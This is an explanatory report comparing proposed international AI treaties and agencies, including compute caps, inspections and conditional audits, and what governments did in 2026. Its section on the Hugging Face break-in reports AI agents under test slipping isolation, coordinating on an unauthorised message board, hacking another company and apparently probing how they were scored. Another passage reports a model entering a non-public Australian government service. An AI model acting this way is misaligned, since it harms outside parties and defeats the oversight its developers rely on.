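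Article XII goes much further by allowing a party to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Its action must be proportionate, and it must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

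A party can leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it can be a target of Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues found no close historical precedent for such strict exit terms. They acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

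### The 2023 and 2025 texts compared

| Subject | Miotti's treaty, 2023 | MIRI's agreement, 2025 | What the change repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | 32-bit operations, no conversion rule | 16-bit equivalent or actual total, whichever is higher | Developers cannot shrink the count by changing number format |
| Compute covered | Compute "required to develop" a system | All training, including fine-tuning | Later training clearly counts |
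| Main limit | No possession or use of systems above 10^24 FLOP | No new training above 10^24 FLOP | States need not recall downloaded models |
| Existing models | Same ban as new ones | At most 10^23 FLOP of further training | Developers cannot keep improving old models |
| Lower limit | Safeguards above 10^21 FLOP | Approval above 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors check fewer runs more closely |
| Changes to limits | Yearly meeting, future agency | Director-General at once, then the Council | Limits can follow faster algorithms |
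| Chip declarations | "Large concentrations" | More than 16 H100-equivalents | States know what to declare |
| Chip supply | No rule | Tracking from the factory, refusal to outsiders | Parties gain leverage over holdouts |
| Algorithms | Defined but unrestricted | Controlled or banned research | The cap loses force more slowly |
| Inspections | Protocol to be negotiated | Access in 24 hours, up to 20 a year | Inspectors have a working procedure |
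| Breaches | No penalty | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force | Violators face consequences |
| Whistleblowers | "Appropriate protections" | No enforceable secrecy contracts, offers of asylum | Informants have somewhere to go if their own government is cheating |
| Withdrawal | Six months | Twelve months and surrender of chips | A state cannot leave with its hardware |

MIRI's draft is much more complete on limits and enforcement, but it lacks several provisions in Miotti's treaty. None of its fifteen articles specifies how states ratify it or when it enters into force, although the 120-day deadline runs from entry into force. It does not require national emergency plans or a hotline between leaders, though an appendix recommends hotlines and incident planning, only as preparatory steps. It also has no article equivalent to Miotti's general promise to share the benefits of AI.

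These omissions matter in the weeks after an accident, because the Chernobyl negotiations suggest that governments accept modest duties to warn and help each other sooner than they accept controls on their industries. A foreign ministry could restore Miotti's emergency, hotline and final clauses with little drafting. It could then offer the duties to warn and help immediately and negotiate the detailed limits later.

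### The draft published with the book

MIRI also published *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* as online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The November agreement seems to be a revision of this draft. It has the same main training limits and most of the same wording, and one comment in the later paper still mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency", which exists only in the book's draft.

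Each party would have one vote in the agency's yearly conference, and a 15-member Executive Council would decide most matters by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the council, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Eight members could approve a challenge inspection in the United States or China even if that country objected, whereas the November agreement let either country block such an inspection.

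The agency would also approve mid-sized training runs differently. If it did not respond within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. The book's draft has no list of approved techniques and no requirement for American and Chinese inspectors to be present.

The earlier draft has a broader research ban, which covers any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. It would also let the agency track researchers' whereabouts, whereas the November version mentions only their employment. The November version restricts other kinds of AI only if they could lead towards superintelligence. This makes it less disruptive, but officials would have to make harder judgements.

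The treaty would be difficult to amend because a single party could block any change to the main text. It differs from the November agreement in how it trades broad consent against speed. In comments on the book's draft, MIRI had already suggested starting with only the United States and China if other arrangements needed too much trust. The drafters also wrote that they were not policy experts and might have made "some foolish mistakes" (MIRI).

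### How far the drafters trust their own text

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but warn that advances in AI could weaken it. They also accept that governments lack the political will to adopt it. They kept all three judgements in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026.

The claim that the cap would be technically sufficient has held up least well. In their 2025 commentary, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, so the agreement could focus on new training and let people keep using old models. METR has since found that AI assistance probably explains most of the faster progress at Anthropic. If models can do much of the research, a freeze on new training leaves some of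 the danger in place.

The draft would make it illegal to use a model for banned research, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish such use from ordinary work. Scher and colleagues anticipated this and wrote that controls on model use would have to be more invasive. A government that took up the text now would need to draft those controls.

MIRI responds to doubts about political will by arguing that support for a policy can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss. It doesn't expect countries to adopt the whole agreement in one step. The United States and China could first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. This gradual route is more politically plausible than immediate adoption, but it takes time, and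 the technical case for the agreement depends on acting early.

### From the compute cap to a ban on superintelligence

Miotti worked at the AI company Conjecture when he wrote the 2023 treaty. He now leads ControlAI, a campaign group he founded. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil wanted the United States and Britain to adopt national compute caps first. The first country to do so would then draft the international treaty.

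The campaign still presses national legislators, but its main demand has changed. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and gives no compute figure. The group's website links to a December 2025 *Guardian* report on scores of British parliamentarians who had joined a call to regulate the most powerful AI systems. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

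The campaign has kept the separate ban on superintelligence from his 2023 treaty but now emphasizes the compute limit less. This makes the demand easier to explain and keeps it from becoming outdated as algorithms improve. But a law still needs a test that officials can apply before a developer has built the banned system, and a compute limit was the simplest one available.

By September 2026, legislators in both countries had proposed bans (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that this was not the right approach.

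Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that month. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (*Reason*, November 2026), it would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A supporter's petition, Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, adds harsh penalties, an independent board of technical experts and a push for a worldwide ban. Congress has not passed the bill.

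The bill and MIRI's agreement could fit together, since the bill's new department could serve as the domestic agency that Article IX requires of each party. But the bill identifies dangerous AI by a list of traits describing what a system can do, which is closer to the actual danger than the agreement's count of operations. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate by capability, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A list of traits also has to exclude ordinary software and existing products, and *Reason*'s headline objection is that the bill's list does not.

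Congress could adopt a national law much faster than states could agree a treaty, because a national law needs no foreign ratification. On its own, though, it would bind only developers under American jurisdiction, and their Chinese rivals are only months behind. In November Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

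### Objections to a general halt

Critics of a halt can object most easily to the research ban. It would make some teaching and publishing illegal, and in the United States it might violate the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the government can automatically classify privately produced nuclear information, because officials dropped the main test case in 1979.

Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a compute cap fails without such a ban. If efficiency triples every year, as they assume, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. After three years it would be below a single chip, and inspectors would have to start monitoring personal computers. A single discovery could also match years of ordinary progress. The Transformer, for example, cut the operations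 needed about sevenfold.

This is a strong argument that a long-lasting cap needs some limit on research, but it doesn't show that governments could enforce one. Officials might manage to track the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers using ordinary hardware could escape notice. Watching people would also be less useful if AI systems did research themselves.

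Using force against countries that never joined is harder to defend. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states would probably act against it with or without a treaty. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They think written conditions for such attacks would make them more predictable and discourage misuse.

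The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers dispute how far it allows a state to strike first. A promise among the parties not to retaliate would not restrain the country under attack, which might have nuclear weapons. The safeguards are also weak against the two leading members, the United States and China. The Council reviews an attack only afterwards and needs consensus to condemn it, so either country could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. The draft's export controls and sanctions raise fewer of these problems, and governments could adopt them without Article XII.

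Many countries would also have to trust the United States and China with a great deal of power. Inspectors from the two countries could refuse training runs anywhere in the coalition, and their governments could change the agreement without a vote by the other members. The same rules would give officials within each country new powers to monitor data centres and researchers.

Scher and colleagues respond mainly to the domestic danger. Without an agreement, they argue, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more than chip inspections would. They suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and transparency to prevent abuse. These measures don't give smaller countries a say. The book's draft does, but the United States and China may refuse to join an agency whose other members can outvote them. The November text gives each of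 the two countries a veto, but either could use it to block a challenge inspection of its own secret site. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to compensate for this.

If the agreement works, the world will certainly lose some benefits of AI, because the agreement's purpose is to prevent more capable general-purpose models. Scher and colleagues accept that it would sacrifice useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead in AI, but they argue that people could go on using current models and developing specialised ones. They also consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and think the halt might need to last for decades.

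That 10 per cent is the risk without the agreement, which would not necessarily remove all of it. If the agreement had an even chance of preventing the danger and otherwise changed nothing, it would lower the risk from 10 per cent to 5. Governments would have to weigh that gain against decades of lost benefits and any new risk of war. A shorter halt would sacrifice fewer benefits, but it might end before researchers had learned how to control superintelligence. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI do the safety research, but Scher and colleagues think early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too unreliable to trust with it.

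*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a related gap in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that governments must adopt one now. Scher and colleagues address the timing more directly, arguing that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear and that every year of delay adds chips that inspectors would have to find.

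## Which later drafts keep an agency or treaty without a general halt?

The two most developed drafts are a conditional treaty from 2025 and Haydn Belfield's plan for an international agency that would control access to advanced chips. The treaty's restrictions would apply only when a model reached a stated threshold or showed a stated danger sign. Under either draft, companies could keep building more powerful models as long as they satisfied inspectors. Governments would probably accept this more readily than the halt MIRI proposed, but someone would have to recognise a dangerous model in time, and rival governments would have to believe the finding.

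### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit organisation, first proposed the idea in an essay for TIME in November 2024. In March 2025 it published a fuller version, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten. The treaty is a list of recommended provisions near the end of the paper, so diplomats would still have to write the clauses.

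The first step is a compute threshold. Developers could train anything below it without review. The drafters left the number open because they thought researchers still had to work out the best level and how to count operations. Earlier proposals ranged from 10^21 FLOP, Miotti's lower limit, to 10^25, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold, decide which operations count towards it, and revise it without having to wait for diplomats to meet. They could also add measures other than compute.

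A model above the threshold goes through three audits:

- A safety institute or another public body tests the model during development, at intervals the institutes approve, and can examine at least some of its inner workings.
- A security audit, which an accredited private firm could carry out, checks whether outsiders could steal the model or its code.
- A governance audit, also open to private firms, checks how the developer manages risk and whether its staff treat safety as a priority.

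The developer must convince the institutes that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. The institutes can ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. If they find the risk unacceptable, member governments must make sure that development pauses. Unlike the MAGIC plan, the treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory.

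These rules do not say whether development continues if an institute is not convinced that a model is safe but has not determined that it is dangerous. They also do not define an unacceptable risk. The TIME essay had suggested keeping a model's risk of escaping control below 0.002 per cent a year, which it described as the limit society accepts for nuclear reactors. The 2025 paper sets no limit for AI. It cites a nuclear figure five times as high, an American regulator's goal of 0.01 per cent a year for damage to a reactor core.

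### An imaginary model under review

Suppose the institutes set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and a company plans to train a model, Heron, with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The company rents 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, so the run will take just under 35 days.

1. The cloud company checks who its customer is and reports the compute the customer uses. The planned total is above the threshold, so Heron comes under review.
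2. Private auditors examine the developer's security and its procedures for managing risk.
3. The national safety institute tests Heron each time the run adds another 10^26 FLOP, or about every twelve days. The first test finds nothing alarming.
4. On day 23 the second test shows that Heron can break into well-defended computer networks without human help.
5. The company submits a safety case, arguing that its filters will block such requests and that nobody can steal the model. The institute rejects the argument and determines that the risk is unacceptable.
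6. The government orders a pause with a third of the training still to do.

The treaty does not specify what evidence would end the pause or how another government could challenge the institute if it had let Heron continue.

The institutes would also have to keep lowering the compute threshold. If training efficiency tripled every year, a competitor could train a model as capable as Heron a year later with 10^26 FLOP, just low enough to avoid review.

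### Belfield's agency and chip agreement

Belfield wrote his plan in September 2024 and posted it in 2025. His International AI Agency would grow out of the safety institutes' network and have the same three tasks as the IAEA: setting standards, monitoring compliance and spreading the benefits. The IAEA's statute requires it both to promote atomic energy and to make sure that its help serves no military purpose. Belfield wanted the same combination for AI, so his agency would encourage frontier training runs once it was satisfied that they were safe and secure.

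National regulators would handle much of the oversight. Companies would first notify their government of any training run above about 10^26 FLOP, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval. They would also have to improve the security of their models. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels, and Belfield noted that no company had reached the third, which would probably be enough to keep out criminal groups. The agency would check national rules against the common standard. It would also monitor companies and data centres directly, whereas Trager and colleagues wanted to certify jurisdictions.

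Under the second part of the plan, a Secure Chips Agreement, states could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield compared this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and proposed building on existing export controls. The parties would start with a registry that gives each chip a unique identity, then track chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits. Later they would add monitoring features to the chips.

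Access to these chips is the main reason to join, because a country needs them to train leading models and run them for large numbers of users. Members could also receive help with technical skills and computing infrastructure, and some assurance that their rivals were not cutting corners. Companies would benefit from common rules, since each new regulator might otherwise ask for the same information in a different form.

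These gains are largest for countries that import all their advanced chips. China could get more secure access to hardware under US export restrictions, but the offer would lose value as Chinese companies learned to make better chips. The United States has the least to gain in hardware because it already has the chips and much of the control over who else gets them, so it would join mainly for the assurance about other countries. Belfield still offers states more than the conditional treaty does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* names trade and benefit-sharing as the most promising incentives, but its recommended provisions include neither.

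Belfield designed the plan to develop slowly and expected it to take years or decades, as the nuclear regime did. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, but it now has 178 member states and conducts intrusive inspections. He also assumed that progress would continue to depend on huge training runs, and accepted that better algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for his institutions. Algorithms and distributed training have both advanced since he wrote, so the plan would still cover the largest developers but miss more of the companies just behind them.

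### What inspectors can achieve without enforcement powers

Critics objected to the comparison with the IAEA from the start. Afina and Lewis (2023) argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that comparing AI to nuclear weapons and climate change was distorting the debate about regulation. Belfield sorted the critics' arguments into three groups: that states do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed anyway.

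He replied that testing would produce the missing evidence about danger. On the second point, he argued that training is physical even if the finished model is not. By 2030 a leading training run might use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. He rejected the third point because most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations.

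Wasil (2024) examined enforcement after inspectors found violations in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, published on *Lawfare*, a website about law and national security. He had written the *Taking control* paper with Miotti the year before. The IAEA can inspect sites, weigh evidence and report a country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can suspend a member's privileges, but it leaves serious penalties to the Council and individual states.

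Wasil's three cases show how much the response to a violation depends on the great powers. Whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, IAEA inspectors confirmed a violation, and sanctions helped bring Iran to a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew from the deal two years later. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its OPCW seat and faced American sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

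Wasil still thought such bodies were worth having, because governments need trustworthy technical information before they can respond to a violation. He also suggested an AI equivalent of the IAEA's emergency centre, which spreads information after an accident and helps countries ask for assistance. He thought an agreement should allow time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, and did not expect any agreement to hold forever.

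Belfield's chip agreement partly avoids the enforcement problem, because countries that make advanced chips could refuse to supply a violator and would not have to wait for the Security Council. This would work against most countries, but not against the United States, which is home to many of the leading AI companies. The United States also abandoned the Iran deal without breaking any rule that inspectors could have enforced.

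### Calls for common standards

Some recent proposals ask for less than an agency with inspectors. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in September that the world has governed dangers such as nuclear weapons and infectious diseases before and must now govern AI too. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, so he knows the limits of an inspectorate from experience.

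Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders, which published its own principles four days later. It wants the United States and China to lead in opening negotiations on common safety standards, and states that the goal "is not to slow progress". In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, published after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, Robinson repeated the group's May 2023 call for an international AI safety body. Such appeals could give a government a mandate to negotiate, but negotiators would still need a text that sets out the rules, like the conditional treaty.

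The Strategic Foresight Group, a research organisation in Mumbai, launched a proposal for a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva in July 2026, according to The Free Press Journal. Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), supported it the following month in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He described a light framework in which states would share definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and joint response plans. He thought rivals could agree to this out of self-preservation.

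A framework convention sets principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. In 2024 Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues listed nine possible protocols in their *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. The protocol on global risks would sort AI by danger. Only an international laboratory could develop AI above a tolerable level of risk, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk until adequate safety measures existed. A small group of countries could adopt this protocol first.

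### Chatham House's three requirements

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, who drew on the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, set three requirements for an "off-the-shelf" treaty.

States need to agree in advance on the treaty's scope, main duties and wording, how they will carry it out and, in general terms, how they will deal with violations. The treaty must also be modular, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis, and easy to amend afterwards. Governments should be ready to enforce it through existing bodies, either instead of new ones or alongside them.

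The first requirement is the hardest for a private draft to meet because it calls for agreement among states as well as a clear text. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest informal talks, perhaps around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. These talks would let governments prepare a draft without committing to adopt it, and leave the worst disputes over sovereignty and burden-sharing until a crisis made adoption possible. This helps diplomats start, but it postpones some of the slowest bargaining until a crisis, when they have the least time.

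| Requirement | Conditional treaty | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Settled core architecture | Partly met: the procedure is clear, but the threshold and the meaning of unacceptable risk are open | Partly met: the agency's tasks and the import rule are clear, but the institutes and summits have yet to write the standards |
| Parts that governments can match to the crisis | Mostly met: they could adopt audits, customer checks or incident reporting separately | Partly met: it has separate phases, but the later ones build on the earlier ones |
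| Use of existing enforcement bodies | Partly met: safety institutes and customs services exist, but the institutes would need new authority to stop a run | Mostly met: export controls already exist, though the most important ones depend on the United States |

No government has agreed to the core of either plan. Neither contains treaty wording, so they are less ready in that respect than Miotti's 2023 text, but governments could use parts of them at once. The conditional treaty proposal calls for countries to start requiring security audits, customer checks by cloud companies and reports of AI incidents before any treaty exists. After a cyberattack, for example, a group of governments could adopt the security audits and incident reports and leave the pause for later.

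### Who decides that a model is dangerous?

A conditional treaty works only if rival states accept the measurement that triggers it. Showing that a model poses an unacceptable risk is much harder than counting training operations, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* acknowledges. Small changes to the wording of a question can change a model's score significantly, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might do harm. Britain's institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

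The paper also cites Luca Righetti, a researcher who pointed out that if a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may not be dangerous. For example, it might answer biology questions well but be of little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon.

Setting a numerical limit on the risk does not solve this. A limit of 0.002 per cent a year allows, on average, one loss of control in 50,000 years of operation. To confirm from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is within this limit, testers would need about 150,000 model-years without a failure (3 ÷ 0.00002). Nuclear engineers can avoid such a wait by combining the known failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable figures for AI. If the limit applied to each model separately, 50 models at the limit would together carry a risk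 of about 0.1 per cent a year.

National interests make agreement harder still. For security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth, so other governments would have to trust its findings. An American institute would then decide whether to stop a leading American model, and its government has told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. China had no official national institute when the drafters wrote, although five Chinese bodies did similar work. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods.

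The danger may also appear before anyone detects it. Heron could have learned to break into networks on day 13 and gone undetected for ten days. A smaller model might acquire the same ability without reaching the compute threshold. Companies can also use a model for their own research before they release it, so harm could begin inside the laboratory.

Supporters of conditional treaties can reasonably answer much of this. The institutes can set the compute threshold low enough to leave a margin, and test more often as a model improves. They can also put the burden of proof on the developer, as Miotti and Wasil recommended, so that doubt leads to a pause. Governments could match the consequences to the strength of the evidence, so that a worrying test result might require only a report and more tests, while a confirmed ability would stop the run. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly propose that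 states agree on "red lines" in advance. Crossing one would trigger a specific response, such as sharing information about an AI-designed biological weapon, even without a full treaty.

States may already be close to agreeing on some red lines. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the Strategic Foresight Group found that the United States, China, the EU, India and others increasingly take complementary approaches to extreme risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and large-scale manipulation of information. Righetti advised starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers and designing a test to produce it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

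This reply is strongest for misuse, because every government has reason to fear terrorists with biological weapons and a trial gives a result that outsiders can check. It is weaker for loss of control, because nobody has an equally convincing experiment and the first clear evidence might be an accident. Two governments could also agree to forbid models that help terrorists but disagree about how to measure that help, and therefore about whether Heron was such a model.

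Another difficulty is that the treaty would require little of governments at first. The 2024 TIME essay said it would leave all existing AI alone, because none was near the level at which people might lose control. A government could therefore sign and give up nothing until the institutes stopped one of its own companies' models, perhaps the best in the world. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary raised this objection and pointed to climate policy, where large economies have resisted giving up their advantages. The threat of losing chip imports could make many countries comply at that point, which is a good reason to combine the conditional treaty with Belfield's chip agreement. But that threat would do little to make the United States comply.

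## Did governments take up the earlier proposals in 2026?

Governments took up some of the ideas, mostly the less demanding ones, and nearly always as non-binding promises. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, twenty countries asked UN members to consider creating an international institution for AI. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and nine countries and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. By early December governments had not agreed on a treaty, an agency with inspectors or a compute cap. The Paris signatories openly built on commitments that governments and companies had made since 2023, but neither they nor the twenty countries named any of the drafts by researchers and campaigners.

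### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

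The break-in began the 2026 window, a second period of high political attention to AI. It had some features of a focusing event, because it was sudden, outsiders could understand it, and it confirmed a worry that leading scientists and company heads had voiced in 2023. But it did far less visible harm than Chernobyl or the September 2001 attacks. The main diplomatic responses came only in late September, when world leaders were gathering in New York anyway for the opening of the UN General Assembly.

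Another incident showed why countries without leading AI companies might want warnings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI had no evidence that individual records were accessed. Australia, like the countries downwind of Chernobyl, depended on information from abroad about something that had already crossed its border.

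The UN had at least one body ready to respond, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which can advise governments but cannot require them to act. On 21 September the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a Future of Life Institute response to the week's events.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The same day, leaders from Norway, Finland and 18 other countries published a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They did not name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but the description fits the July break-in, so the incident apparently helped draw their attention to the problem.

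The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

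The third request is the closest any group of governments came in these months to the agency proposed in 2023. Ho and colleagues had given their Advanced AI Governance Organization the first two functions, setting standards and perhaps monitoring compliance. OpenAI's founders had also proposed an authority that would oversee projects above a threshold of capability or compute.

However, the leaders asked for much less to happen when a model reached the threshold. The authority OpenAI proposed could have restricted the model's deployment, and the later conditional treaty would stop its development after a dangerous finding. Under the September call, states would only have to meet. The text does not specify the threshold, who would measure a model's capability, or what states could decide at the meeting. Still, a guaranteed meeting could be useful, since governments would not have to argue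 during a crisis about whether to hold one.

The first request is for companies to develop protocols that include "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company. None of the signatories promised to pass a law requiring it.

In *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, Garekar (2026) described the call as a demand for binding government oversight, but the call's text contains no binding terms. A government could sign it, explore the idea of an institution, decide against one and still fully comply.

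News reports also disagreed about how many countries had signed. The Finnish president's office listed 22 people, with Norway's prime minister first, but two of them represented Finland and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. Aguirre wrote of 22 countries, perhaps because he counted names. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, counted 21. The call remained open to other leaders, so a country may have joined overnight, or the two lists may have been counted differently.

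The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, and their absence mattered more than the exact number of signatories. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

### Trump's speech and the Security Council

In his farewell address to the General Assembly on 22 September, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. OpenAI's founders had suggested a similar yearly limit on the growth of capability in 2023. Presidents Macron of France and Stubb of Finland also pressed for stronger controls.

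President Trump spoke the same day and rejected global control of AI. He announced that US government documents would now call it "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now ‘super intelligence’*). The term here covers AI in general, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence that the 2023 proposals addressed. Trump promised to encourage the technology and described its development as a race with China. His position matched what Kratsios had told the Security Council a year earlier, so the break-in had not moved the American government towards an international regulator.

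The next day three company leaders briefed the Security Council: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked. According to Aguirre, they asked the Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Executives had already joined scientists in warning that AI was developing faster than people could learn to manage its risks, and the leaders behind the September call had cited those warnings.

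These requests were more modest than OpenAI's own proposal of May 2023, which included inspections, compulsory audits and limits on deployment. They were closer to the cooperation on safety testing that governments and companies had agreed to at Bletchley, though incident disclosure went a little further. Disclosure also suited all three speakers, since Hugging Face had been the victim of an incident that began in another company's test.

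The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. However, one of the five countries with a veto had rejected global control of AI the day before the briefing. The companies' appearance could therefore add to political attention, but it could not give the Council a realistic chance to legislate.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter in 2023, called for national laws this time. Aguirre wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement. He also wanted countries to shut out of their markets any company that could not meet basic safety requirements. Trager and colleagues had also proposed restricting market access, but their scheme would have excluded goods from uncertified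 jurisdictions rather than individual companies.

### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an international institution to set common technical standards for AI, and gave the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had called for a common international legal framework in his speech.

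Balakrishnan did not want a pause. He thought it was too late for one because of superpower rivalry and the financial incentives for companies that already had frontier models. He compared safeguards to the brakes and seat belts that let people drive a powerful car quickly. He wanted rigorous tests before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems could do and ways to intervene when they misbehaved. He also argued that all states needed a meaningful stake in any agreement, including those without advanced models or great wealth.

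This would keep the agency proposed in 2023 but drop the cap. A framework convention is easier to start than Miotti's treaty because states can postpone details such as thresholds and inspection rights. For the same reason, adopting one would not by itself stop training runs or open them to inspection.

The name resembles that of the 2024 *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, but this is weak evidence that Singapore used their paper. Both names recall the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which diplomats know well. The paper also proposes an international laboratory for the riskier kinds of AI, which Balakrishnan did not suggest.

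### The channel between the United States and China

China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi was then on a state visit to Washington, and when it ended both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would take place in November.

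CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

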